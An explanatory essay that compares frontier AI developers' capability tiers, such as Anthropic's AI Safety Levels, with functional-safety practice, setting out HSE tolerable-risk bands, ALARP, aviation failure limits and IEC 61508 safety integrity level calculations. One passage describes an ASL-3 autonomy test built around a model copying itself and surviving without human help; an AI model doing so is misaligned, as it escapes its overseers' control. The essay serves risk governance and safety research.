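# Setting AI capability tiers by explicit tolerable-risk targets, as functional safety standards do

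## AI capability tiers and the safety-engineering alternative

An AI capability tier is a range of model ability to which a developer attaches a set of safeguards. Many companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish policies with such tiers. For instance, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the policy commits the company to guard that model more closely against theft and misuse.

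Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protective systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Engineers in this field also use graded levels, called safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. But they set the level differently, starting with the tolerable risk, which is the risk that a society or its regulator accepts in a given context, stated before anyone judges the particular system. They then work out how reliable the protective equipment has to be. To set AI capability tiers in the same way, a developer or regulator would first state how much risk may remain, then choose the boundaries between tiers, and the safeguards in each, to stay under that limit.

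### Basic terms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a study of how to argue that a frontier AI system is safe, uses the standard vocabulary of safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safeguard is any measure that lowers either.

When a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, the petrol is the hazard. Overfilling the tank is a hazardous event, because spilled petrol gives off vapour that can catch fire. The risk depends on how often the tank would overflow and how many people a fire would hurt. Safeguards can reduce either one. A sensor that closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full makes an overflow less likely, and a wall around the tank reduces the harm if one happens by keeping the spill from spreading.

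For a chatbot with expert knowledge of virology, the hazard is that knowledge, and the hazardous event is a malicious user obtaining working instructions for a pathogen they could not have made alone. AI researchers usually speak of a "threat model" here, which Feakins and colleagues treat as the apparent counterpart of a hazardous event. The developer can train the chatbot to refuse such requests, screen conversations with a second program, or restrict who may use the system. Here too, the risk depends on how often an attempt would succeed despite these safeguards and on how many people it would kill.

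A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not proceed without changes. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They suggest that a risk threshold for AI might cap how much a system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

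Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had set capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A practical reason is that companies can test what a model is able to do, whereas the researchers consider estimates of the resulting risk still "highly unreliable". But a company that releases a model without stating a limit still accepts some risk. In the researchers' example, it could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions.

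### The laboratory origin of AI tiers

The practice of publishing AI tiers began in September 2023, when the AI company Anthropic issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which set graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but were in practice no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Anthropic placed its own model, Claude 2, at this level. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help with a catastrophic attack or that showed a low level of autonomy.

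For ASL-2 and ASL-3, Anthropic listed containment measures, which protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft, and deployment measures, which govern its use. The company committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

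Anthropic's scheme uses numbers for severity and ability, but words for likelihood. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes. In its test for autonomy, a model reaches ASL-3 if it succeeds on 50% of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A model also qualifies for ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic left it to judgement how large an increase counts as substantial.

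Anthropic's condition for releasing an ASL-3 model is similar. The company promised to hold such a model back until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, "finds no risk of catastrophe". Red-teaming can miss a danger that exists, and the condition sets no maximum for the chance of this, even though it sounds stricter than any numerical limit.

The biosafety levels help to explain why. Two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publish them in an advisory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. ABSA International, a biosafety association, describes the four levels in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). Level 1 is for well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy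 adults ill, and its precautions include gloves, hand-washing and decontamination. Level 4 is for organisms that cause frequently fatal diseases with no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear full-body suits with their own air supply, enter through airlocks and shower on the way out. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below it. The criteria concern the organism, working practices, protective equipment and the building, and ABSA International's summary of them includes no maximum probability of infection or escape.

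Officials assign each organism to one of four risk groups according to its danger, and the risk group traditionally determined the biosafety level. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (July 2026) recounts that an organism in risk group 2 automatically called for biosafety level 2, however the laboratory handled it. Biosafety specialists are moving away from that rule. Stony Brook University, for example, advises its laboratories to consider the procedure as well as the organism, and notes that staff may safely handle some risk group 3 agents at biosafety level 2 under certain conditions.

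Likelihood and severity do therefore enter into biosafety decisions, but usually as rankings. For example, CDC offers laboratories a spreadsheet called the *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026). Users score six factors that bear on likelihood, such as staff training and ventilation, and two that bear on consequences, each from 1 to 4. The spreadsheet weights the scores, adds them up and plots the result on a coloured chart. Its designers, who do not speak officially for the agency, warn that a score of 4 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 2. They leave each institution to decide where on the chart risk becomes unacceptable.

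*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) states that biosafety levels are based on the traits of the organism, not on the maximum risk that an experiment may carry. NIH had hired the two biosafety analysts' consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess research on influenza and coronaviruses during a US moratorium on "gain-of-function" experiments. NIH asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the firm could estimate only how risky some experiments were relative to others, because nobody had collected enough data on laboratory accidents or on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Without absolute numbers, Ritterson and Casagrande recalled, the policy debate kept returning to the unsettled question of what baseline risk was acceptable. They argued that with better data, officials could begin to define each level by the maximum risk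 it allows.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which set no numerical tolerable risk. It also had less evidence to work from than a biosafety officer does. Scientists can study the pathogens that the highest biosafety levels cover, whereas the higher ASLs, as Anthropic acknowledged, were for systems that nobody had yet built.

### The Seoul commitments

Other developers soon published policies of the same general kind. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to name the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".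 According to the UK government, they also promised, in the most extreme circumstances, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By March 2025, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records, four more companies had joined and twelve had published a policy. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

"Intolerable" is close to the language of functional safety, but the text did not require companies to give figures. Koessler and colleagues point out that it allowed companies to define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company could therefore meet the commitment with a capability threshold alone. Governments aimed for something closer to a common limit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which reports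 the end of the summit, states that 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

### Two routes to a level

In outline, the two methods run as follows:

- **Functional safety:** tolerable risk → required risk reduction → required reliability of the safeguard.
- **AI frameworks:** observed capability → list of safeguards.

Suppose the petrol tank would overflow dangerously once in ten years without the automatic valve, and the regulator tolerates one such overflow in ten thousand years. The valve must then fail no more than once in every thousand times it is needed. An engineer can compare that requirement with the record of real valves and reject any valve that falls short.

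For the chatbot, testers find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company applies the safeguards that its framework lists for the new tier. These safeguards may be good, but without a stated tolerable risk the company has no standard for judging whether they are good enough, or whether weaker and cheaper ones would do. The closest thing to a reliability standard was Anthropic's 2023 requirement that thieves without state backing be "unlikely" to succeed in stealing the weights of an ASL-3 model. An engineer would ask for a number instead of "unlikely". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) spoke of safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". That phrase has the form of a risk target but contains no figure.

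In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues called AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels a "potential analogue" of SILs. They explain that engineers first assess the risk to determine the target SIL, then decide how much risk reduction they need and how to achieve it. They also note that SILs are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set their own levels under voluntary commitments. They suggest writing standards for the separate hazards within each AI level, much as carmakers have a version of SILs in the automotive standard ISO 26262.

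The analogy is still loose. Both schemes have numbered or named levels with increasingly strict requirements, but the levels grade different things. A SIL grades how reliable a particular protective action must be. An ASL, as Anthropic first defined it, refers mainly to a package of safeguards, and only by extension to the models that need them. Feakins and colleagues note that safety specialists have long had reservations about SILs, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. They propose the comparison as a direction for research and do not derive an AI level from a risk target.

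Setting AI capability tiers by tolerable risk would require a method that AI frameworks lack, one for working out how reliable a model's safeguards must be to meet a stated risk target, given what the model can do and how people might misuse it. It is unclear whether anyone can develop such a method while the risk estimates it depends on are still so poor. Even if one developer did, others might not be able to adopt the same scale, so that a given tier meant the same remaining risk whoever built the model.

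## What tolerable risk means and how the numbers were chosen

A regulator that works from tolerable risk first has to quantify it. In the UK, this began with nuclear power. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published a first version in 1988 and a revised one, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all the industries HSE regulates.

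In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it to gain some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly, though they still want it reduced where possible. An acceptable risk is one they will take more or less as it is. A negligible risk is too small to change how they behave. One example is the risk of being killed by lightning, which HSE put at one in ten million a year. Zero risk does not exist, since even a person who stays at home may die in a house fire.

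Road traffic is a tolerated risk. When HSE wrote in 1992, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads. People kept driving, but the authorities kept working to prevent accidents through road design and traffic law. Tolerability is a judgement for society as a whole, and HSE accepts that some individuals would not agree to run the risk.

### HSE's three bands

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It rules out activities in the unacceptable band, whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. In the tolerable band, an activity may go ahead if the operator has assessed the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable band, HSE does not usually press for further precautions, but the operator still has a legal duty to take reasonable ones.

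For risks of death, HSE attached numbers to the boundaries. Each is the yearly chance that a particular person will die from the activity.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The riskier groups in risky industries, such as miners at the coal face and roofers |
| Limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
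| Top of the broadly acceptable band | 1 in 1,000,000 | The risk of electrocution at home |

HSE based the limit for workers on existing death rates. In 1992 it found that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and noted that this happened to match the risk from traffic. For the lowest boundary, it looked for a risk that does not worry people or change their ordinary behaviour.

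HSE also adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, had suggested that figure as the limit on risk to the public. HSE declined to apply it to every industrial plant, but agreed that a new nuclear station could broadly achieve it.

HSE reported in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and about 1 in 15,000 mining and quarrying workers died at work, both far below the limit for workers. A low average risk does not always rule out action. Gas accidents in the late 1990s killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, faced a much higher risk than average.

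HSE describes the figures as guidelines and wrote them to explain its own decisions, not to instruct companies, but industry uses them widely. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how practitioners apply them.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

In practice, most decisions about tolerable risk depend on the ALARP duty. Its usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer may omit a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

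Companies seldom need to calculate this, because HSE expects them to start from established good practice, such as a guard on a machine's moving parts, and has found that to be enough in most cases. Where good practice does not settle the question, an analyst can compare costs with benefits. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, the figure the government used for road safety.

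Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every year, and a new valve would halve that risk. Over 20 years the valve would prevent 0.05 deaths on average (100 people × 20 years × 1/40,000). If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, the benefit is worth £50,000 before discounting. If the valve costs £60,000, the company still has to fit it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

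The 1949 judgment gives no multiple at which a cost becomes gross. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the UK government commissioned, describes the multiples that the nuclear industry uses. An operator at the upper boundary of the tolerable band may refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, and this factor falls to one at the lower boundary. With a factor of five, the chemical works would have to pay up to £250,000 for its valve. HSE does not consider whether the company can afford the measure, because it wants the same standard for rich and poor firms.

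The framework therefore sets a ceiling on the risk to each individual, whatever the benefits to others, and applies a cost test below it. HSE explains that a cost test alone would not limit the risk one person might bear for the good of everyone else, and that a ceiling alone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, with precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

### Risk to one person and risk to society

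The limits in the table are for individual risk. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* illustrates how this differs from the risk to a group. If a second operator joins the first at the same spot in a plant, each faces the same risk as the first did alone, but an explosion could now kill two people. An individual limit is therefore no stricter for a chemical works beside a housing estate than for an identical remote one, provided the nearest neighbour faces the same danger.

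Regulators use the term "societal risk" for the danger of harm to many people at once, and often show it on an F–N curve. For each number N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require a site's curve to stay below it.

HSE based its limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where it had studied the risk of a major accident. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk that remained after safety improvements to be just tolerable. HSE derived from this a criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The criterion is only loosely linked to Canvey, because HSE's 1992 document had given the same frequency for an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties, a word that can include the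 injured.

To extend this single point into a line, the regulator has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency, F, should fall as the number of deaths, N, rises. A common formula is F = C/Nᵃ, where C sets the height of the line and *a* sets its steepness. If *a* is 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. A line through HSE's criterion would then allow an accident that kills 500 or more once in 50,000 years. If *a* is 2, the line would allow it only once in 500,000 years. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites has used the steeper slope, permitting an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and at least 100 deaths once in ten million years.

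The argument for the steeper line is that the harm from a disaster grows faster than its death toll. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, and HSE noted that a very large nuclear accident would also leave land and buildings unusable. The objection is that a steep line treats a death in a disaster as worse than a death in a small accident, and can draw money towards rare catastrophes when it would save more lives if spent on ordinary hazards. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that there was no agreed way to weight different kinds of death.

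Any such limit also depends on what the regulator counts as one source of risk. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it thought it could not say how many reactors the country should tolerate, partly because nobody knew how safe future designs would be. It chose instead to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant, so the total permitted risk rises with every plant that opens.

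### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators went further and divided a tolerable accident rate among the parts of an aircraft. The result is the limit mentioned earlier of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older piece of European guidance, contains the reasoning:

1. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse.
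3. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that target until engineers have analysed all its systems together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.
4. An equal share for each condition is one in a billion flight-hours.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Sassofia (2024), a training company, describes the current European rule the same way. In the United States, the aviation regulator's guidance on the equivalent rule, FAA *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability of a failure condition per flight-hour, the unit used for the limit.

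Accounts differ on the past accident rate used to derive the limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with four system-related accidents per ten million hours, not one. It then tightens the target to less than one, because it holds that an objective should improve safety, and divides by 100 in the same way. Both accounts reach the same limit, but the Federation's requires new aircraft to be at least four times safer than past ones, while the other requires them only to match past performance.

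A limit of one in a billion per flight hour still allows for accidents over the life of a successful aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 75 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of causing an accident in that fleet. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected total would be seven or eight accidents. The limit covers only the tenth of accidents that come from aircraft systems, and aviation deals with mistakes in design and software through separate assurance levels.

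### Nuclear goals and railway rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its targets relative to the risks Americans already face. Under its 1986 safety goals, an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby nuclear plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of accidental death from all other causes. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and 1 in 500 dies of cancer, the limits are 1 in 2 million a year for the first goal and 1 in 500,000 for the second.

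A German railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts with the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The rule puts their death rate at 1 in 5,000 a year. A new railway system may add no more than a twentieth of that to anyone's risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The share is small because people depend on many technical systems at once, and each adds risk. The rule would become stricter if child mortality fell and someone updated the figure, even if railways had not changed.

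French railways have used a different test, under which a new system must be "globally" at least as good as the existing system it resembles. "Globally" refers to total risk, so a designer may accept more danger from one hazard in exchange for less from another. The designer needs a comparable system with a known record and must assume that its users were content with it, but doesn't have to decide how much risk people should tolerate.

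All of these rules are based on counts of past deaths or accidents. The French test and the aviation limit require accident records from similar machines. The US goals and the German rule use general death statistics, so a regulator could in principle set this kind of limit for a technology with no accident record, such as frontier AI. Someone would still have to estimate the technology's risk to find out whether it met the limit.

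### Objections and replies

A critic can fairly call many of these figures arbitrary. The aviation guidance itself uses the word, and a different count of failure conditions would have produced a different limit. Limits also vary by country. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists 1 in 10,000 a year for large industrial plants in the UK, but 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands. These figures can be partly defended because they serve different purposes. The British figure is a ceiling, which can be a round number if operators rarely come near it, and the ALARP duty is supposed to push most plants well below it.

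A deeper problem with basing limits on existing death rates is that these rates show what workers put up with, not what they or anyone else considered right. Roofers, for example, may have put up with their risk because they could not find better work. HSE responded by publishing its reasoning, inviting comments and saying that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. This process gives the limits some legitimacy, but it does not make death rates a better guide to what risks people ought to bear.

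Limits based on past performance can also tighten without any new evidence of harm. The Taskforce points to radiation targets from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE. Some of these targets became stricter in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, while estimates of the risk had barely changed. The target for people living near a site comes instead from dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk, one in a million a year, by an estimated 5% risk of death per sievert of radiation, which gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. For comparison, the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

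ONR uses these targets to tell its inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements, and defenders say the targets do not bind companies. The Taskforce replies that both inspectors and companies treat them as goals. The comparison with background radiation is weaker than it looks because, as HSE observed in 1992, people demand much lower levels for risks that others add to their lives. People in Cornwall receive about 5.6 millisieverts a year more than the national average, mostly from natural radon gas. By ONR's conversion, that extra dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,600, which is above HSE's limit for the public. Most people would not conclude that a company may impose the same risk on its neighbours.

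The opposite complaint about the ALARP duty is that it is too vague. An operator cannot be sure what a court will consider grossly disproportionate, and may buy an expensive precaution to avoid an argument. The Taskforce describes an inspector who challenged the position of a fuel pool in a proven reactor design. One suggested alternative required a ramp 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. A Supreme Court judge added to the doubt in *Quantum v Baker* by calling the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* recounts.

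The Taskforce wanted Parliament to replace the test with plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to appoint a panel to clarify HSE's terms for the nuclear sector. It kept HSE's framework, saying that the framework's broad definitions leave room for innovation. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), the academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object that the reforms are based on assumption and downplay safety risks. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk terms was more than 90 days late by the end of September.

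Some people also find it wrong to put a price on life. HSE answers that its £1 million represents what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of any particular person. If an average person would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them. A regulator that refused to name a figure would still imply one each time it required one precaution and excused another. The figure depends on the kind of death. HSE doubled it for cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying that way, and it planned research to check this.

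## How a safety integrity level is derived from a risk target

Once a regulator or company has stated a tolerable frequency for an accident, engineers can work out how reliable the protective equipment must be. The main international standard for this is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers protective systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as a pressure sensor wired to a computer that closes a valve. The current edition is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010). Voting on a third edition (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Part 5 contains the methods for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL), and the only significant changes IEC (2026) lists for that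 part are updated references and alignment with the other parts.

IEC provides a framework and several example methods for determining a SIL, but it does not assign SILs to particular equipment, and engineers can choose their own method. All the example methods compare the risk without protection to the tolerable risk.

### The steps of the method

Suppose that a vessel at a gas plant could burst if the pressure inside rose too far. An engineer would proceed roughly as follows:

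1. Define the "equipment under control", which is whatever creates the hazard. Here it is the vessel and its pipework. The engineer also describes the ordinary control system that runs them from day to day.
2. Analyse the hazards, including those from faults and foreseeable misuse. IEC wants sabotage considered here too, but leaves security measures to other standards.
3. Estimate how often the hazardous event would happen without any dedicated safeguards, using records from similar plants, failure databases or calculation.
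4. State the tolerable frequency for an event with those consequences, based on criteria like HSE's.
5. Divide the unprotected frequency by the tolerable one. The result is the necessary risk reduction.
6. Allocate that reduction among the safeguards, such as a relief valve that vents excess gas and an automatic shutdown.
7. Find the SIL for each safety function, meaning a specific protective action such as "close the inlet valve when the pressure passes a set limit".

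The equipment under control can be something other than a machine. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, applies the steps to pedestrians crossing a busy road. He treats the flow of traffic as the equipment under control, and the care that drivers already take as part of its control system. Planners could reduce the risk with a signal-controlled crossing, a footbridge or a bypass. Only the signals would receive a SIL, because IEC classes them as a safety-related system and the footbridge and bypass as "other risk reduction measures".

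The unprotected frequency is often hard to estimate, because existing controls prevent most of the accidents that would reveal it. Fowler criticises a claim that automated driving would make roads safer because human error plays a part in 85% of accidents. Accident records leave out the far larger number of crashes that drivers avoid, which an automated system would also have to avoid.

Engineers can also make the unprotected risk look small by assuming that the ordinary control system is very reliable. IEC limits this by requiring anyone who claims that a control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) to design and assess it as a safety system.

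IEC also allows a method that does not use the unprotected frequency. The engineer estimates how likely the hazardous event is to injure someone, and works out from that how often the event can be allowed to occur. Fowler considers this method more practical for transport.

### Why there are two tables

IEC defines the four SILs with two sets of numbers. The first set is for "low demand" functions, which have to act no more than once a year. It is based on the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD.

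| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The second is for functions that act more than once a year or work continuously. It uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Approximate average time to failure |
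|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |

The right-hand columns come from *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004), a paper by safety consultants to the process industries. They are not part of the standard.

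Foord and colleagues use the example of a car to explain why two measures are needed. An airbag may go unused for years. If it is broken, nobody is hurt until there is also a crash, so the frequency of harm is the frequency of crashes multiplied by the airbag's PFD. Steering is in constant use, and its failure can cause an accident at once, so the relevant measure is how often it fails.

The two scales match at about one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.1 that has to act once a year will fail dangerously 0.1 times a year on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the highest rate allowed for SIL 1 in the second table.

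Using one name for two measures has caused "considerable confusion", according to Foord and colleagues. They describe a function that fails once in 50 years on average and achieves a different SIL for each of the two hazards it protects against. One hazard arises every two weeks, so the hourly table applies and the function achieves SIL 1. The other arises once in ten years. The fortnightly demands serve as tests that expose any failure quickly, so the PFD for this rare hazard is only about 0.0004, which is SIL 3.

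### A worked example

Suppose that without dedicated safeguards, the gas plant's vessel would have a dangerous overpressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The tolerable frequency is 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. The necessary risk reduction is 0.1 ÷ 0.00002 = 5,000.

A relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so the automatic shutdown must reduce it by the remaining factor of 500. The shutdown's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be at most 1 ÷ 500 = 0.002, which falls within SIL 2.

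A 1997 draft of the standard, IEC (1997), gives the general formula for a single protective system:

PFD ≤ Fₜ ÷ Fₙₚ

Fₜ is the tolerable frequency and Fₙₚ is the frequency with no protection. When another safeguard also reduces the risk, the engineer first divides Fₙₚ by that safeguard's risk reduction factor. In the example, this gives 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 a year, and dividing Fₜ by that result gives 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002.

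The answer changes with the estimates:

| Case | Unprotected frequency (per year) | Relief valve's factor | PFD required of shutdown | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 10 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Overpressure ten times as frequent | 1 | 10 | 0.0002 | 3 |
| Better relief valve | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 |

If overpressure is ten times as frequent, the shutdown must reduce risk by a factor of 5,000, and at one demand a year it still just qualifies for the first table. The third case may be the most realistic, since Foord and colleagues report that relief valves usually qualify for a factor of 100. A tenfold error in an estimate moves the result by one level.

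The specification for the shutdown has to include the required PFD of 0.002 as well as the level, SIL 2, because each SIL covers a tenfold range of PFDs. A function with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2, but with it the vessel would suffer a dangerous overpressure 0.00009 times a year, more than four times the tolerable frequency.

The calculation also assumes that the relief valve and the shutdown fail independently. A single cause, such as freezing weather, could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happened in one of every thousand overpressures, it alone would produce 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 unprotected overpressures a year, five times the tolerable frequency, however reliable each safeguard was the rest of the time.

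A low PFD also doesn't help if the protective action is the wrong one. A shutdown that always works but closes the valve too slowly will not save the vessel. One that operates at the wrong moment may create a new danger, such as a pressure surge back up the pipe. Fowler argues that engineers should first ask how much risk the safety function would remove if it never failed. He found that some safety practices in rail and air traffic management placed too much emphasis on reliability and too little on this question.

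High SILs are uncommon in the process industries. Foord and colleagues report that, of 300 protective functions on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. A platform of that size might have a single SIL 3 requirement, and SIL 4 is very rare. When an assessment results in SIL 3 or 4, Foord and colleagues advise checking whether the plant relies too heavily on its automatic protection and needs a redesign.

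The IEC does not allow anyone to claim a PFD below 0.00001, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, for a single protective system. It regards these figures as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. If a hazard needs more risk reduction than that, the rest must come from other safeguards or a safer design.

### Layer of protection analysis

Accidents usually have several possible causes, and a safeguard may work against some of them but not others. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers developed, therefore gives each cause its own row in a table. For each row, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, then adds up the results for all the rows.

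Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, give the example of a rotor that spins too fast, breaks its casing and kills someone nearby:

| Cause | Times a year | Control system | Restricted access | Other mitigation | Resulting deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Load is lost | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
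| Clutch fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The last column counts fatal accidents, not individual deaths. The control system has a value of 1 in the top row because it cannot protect against its own failure. In the other rows it stops nine events in ten. The last column totals 0.0021 fatal accidents a year, and the tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year. A new safety function therefore needs a PFD of about 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

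Disputes in a LOPA are likely to be mostly about which layers to credit. Foord and colleagues allow a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm if it is independent of the control system and the operator has enough time and an effective action to take. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against crediting too many layers, especially ones that depend on an operator, who may be overloaded in an emergency.

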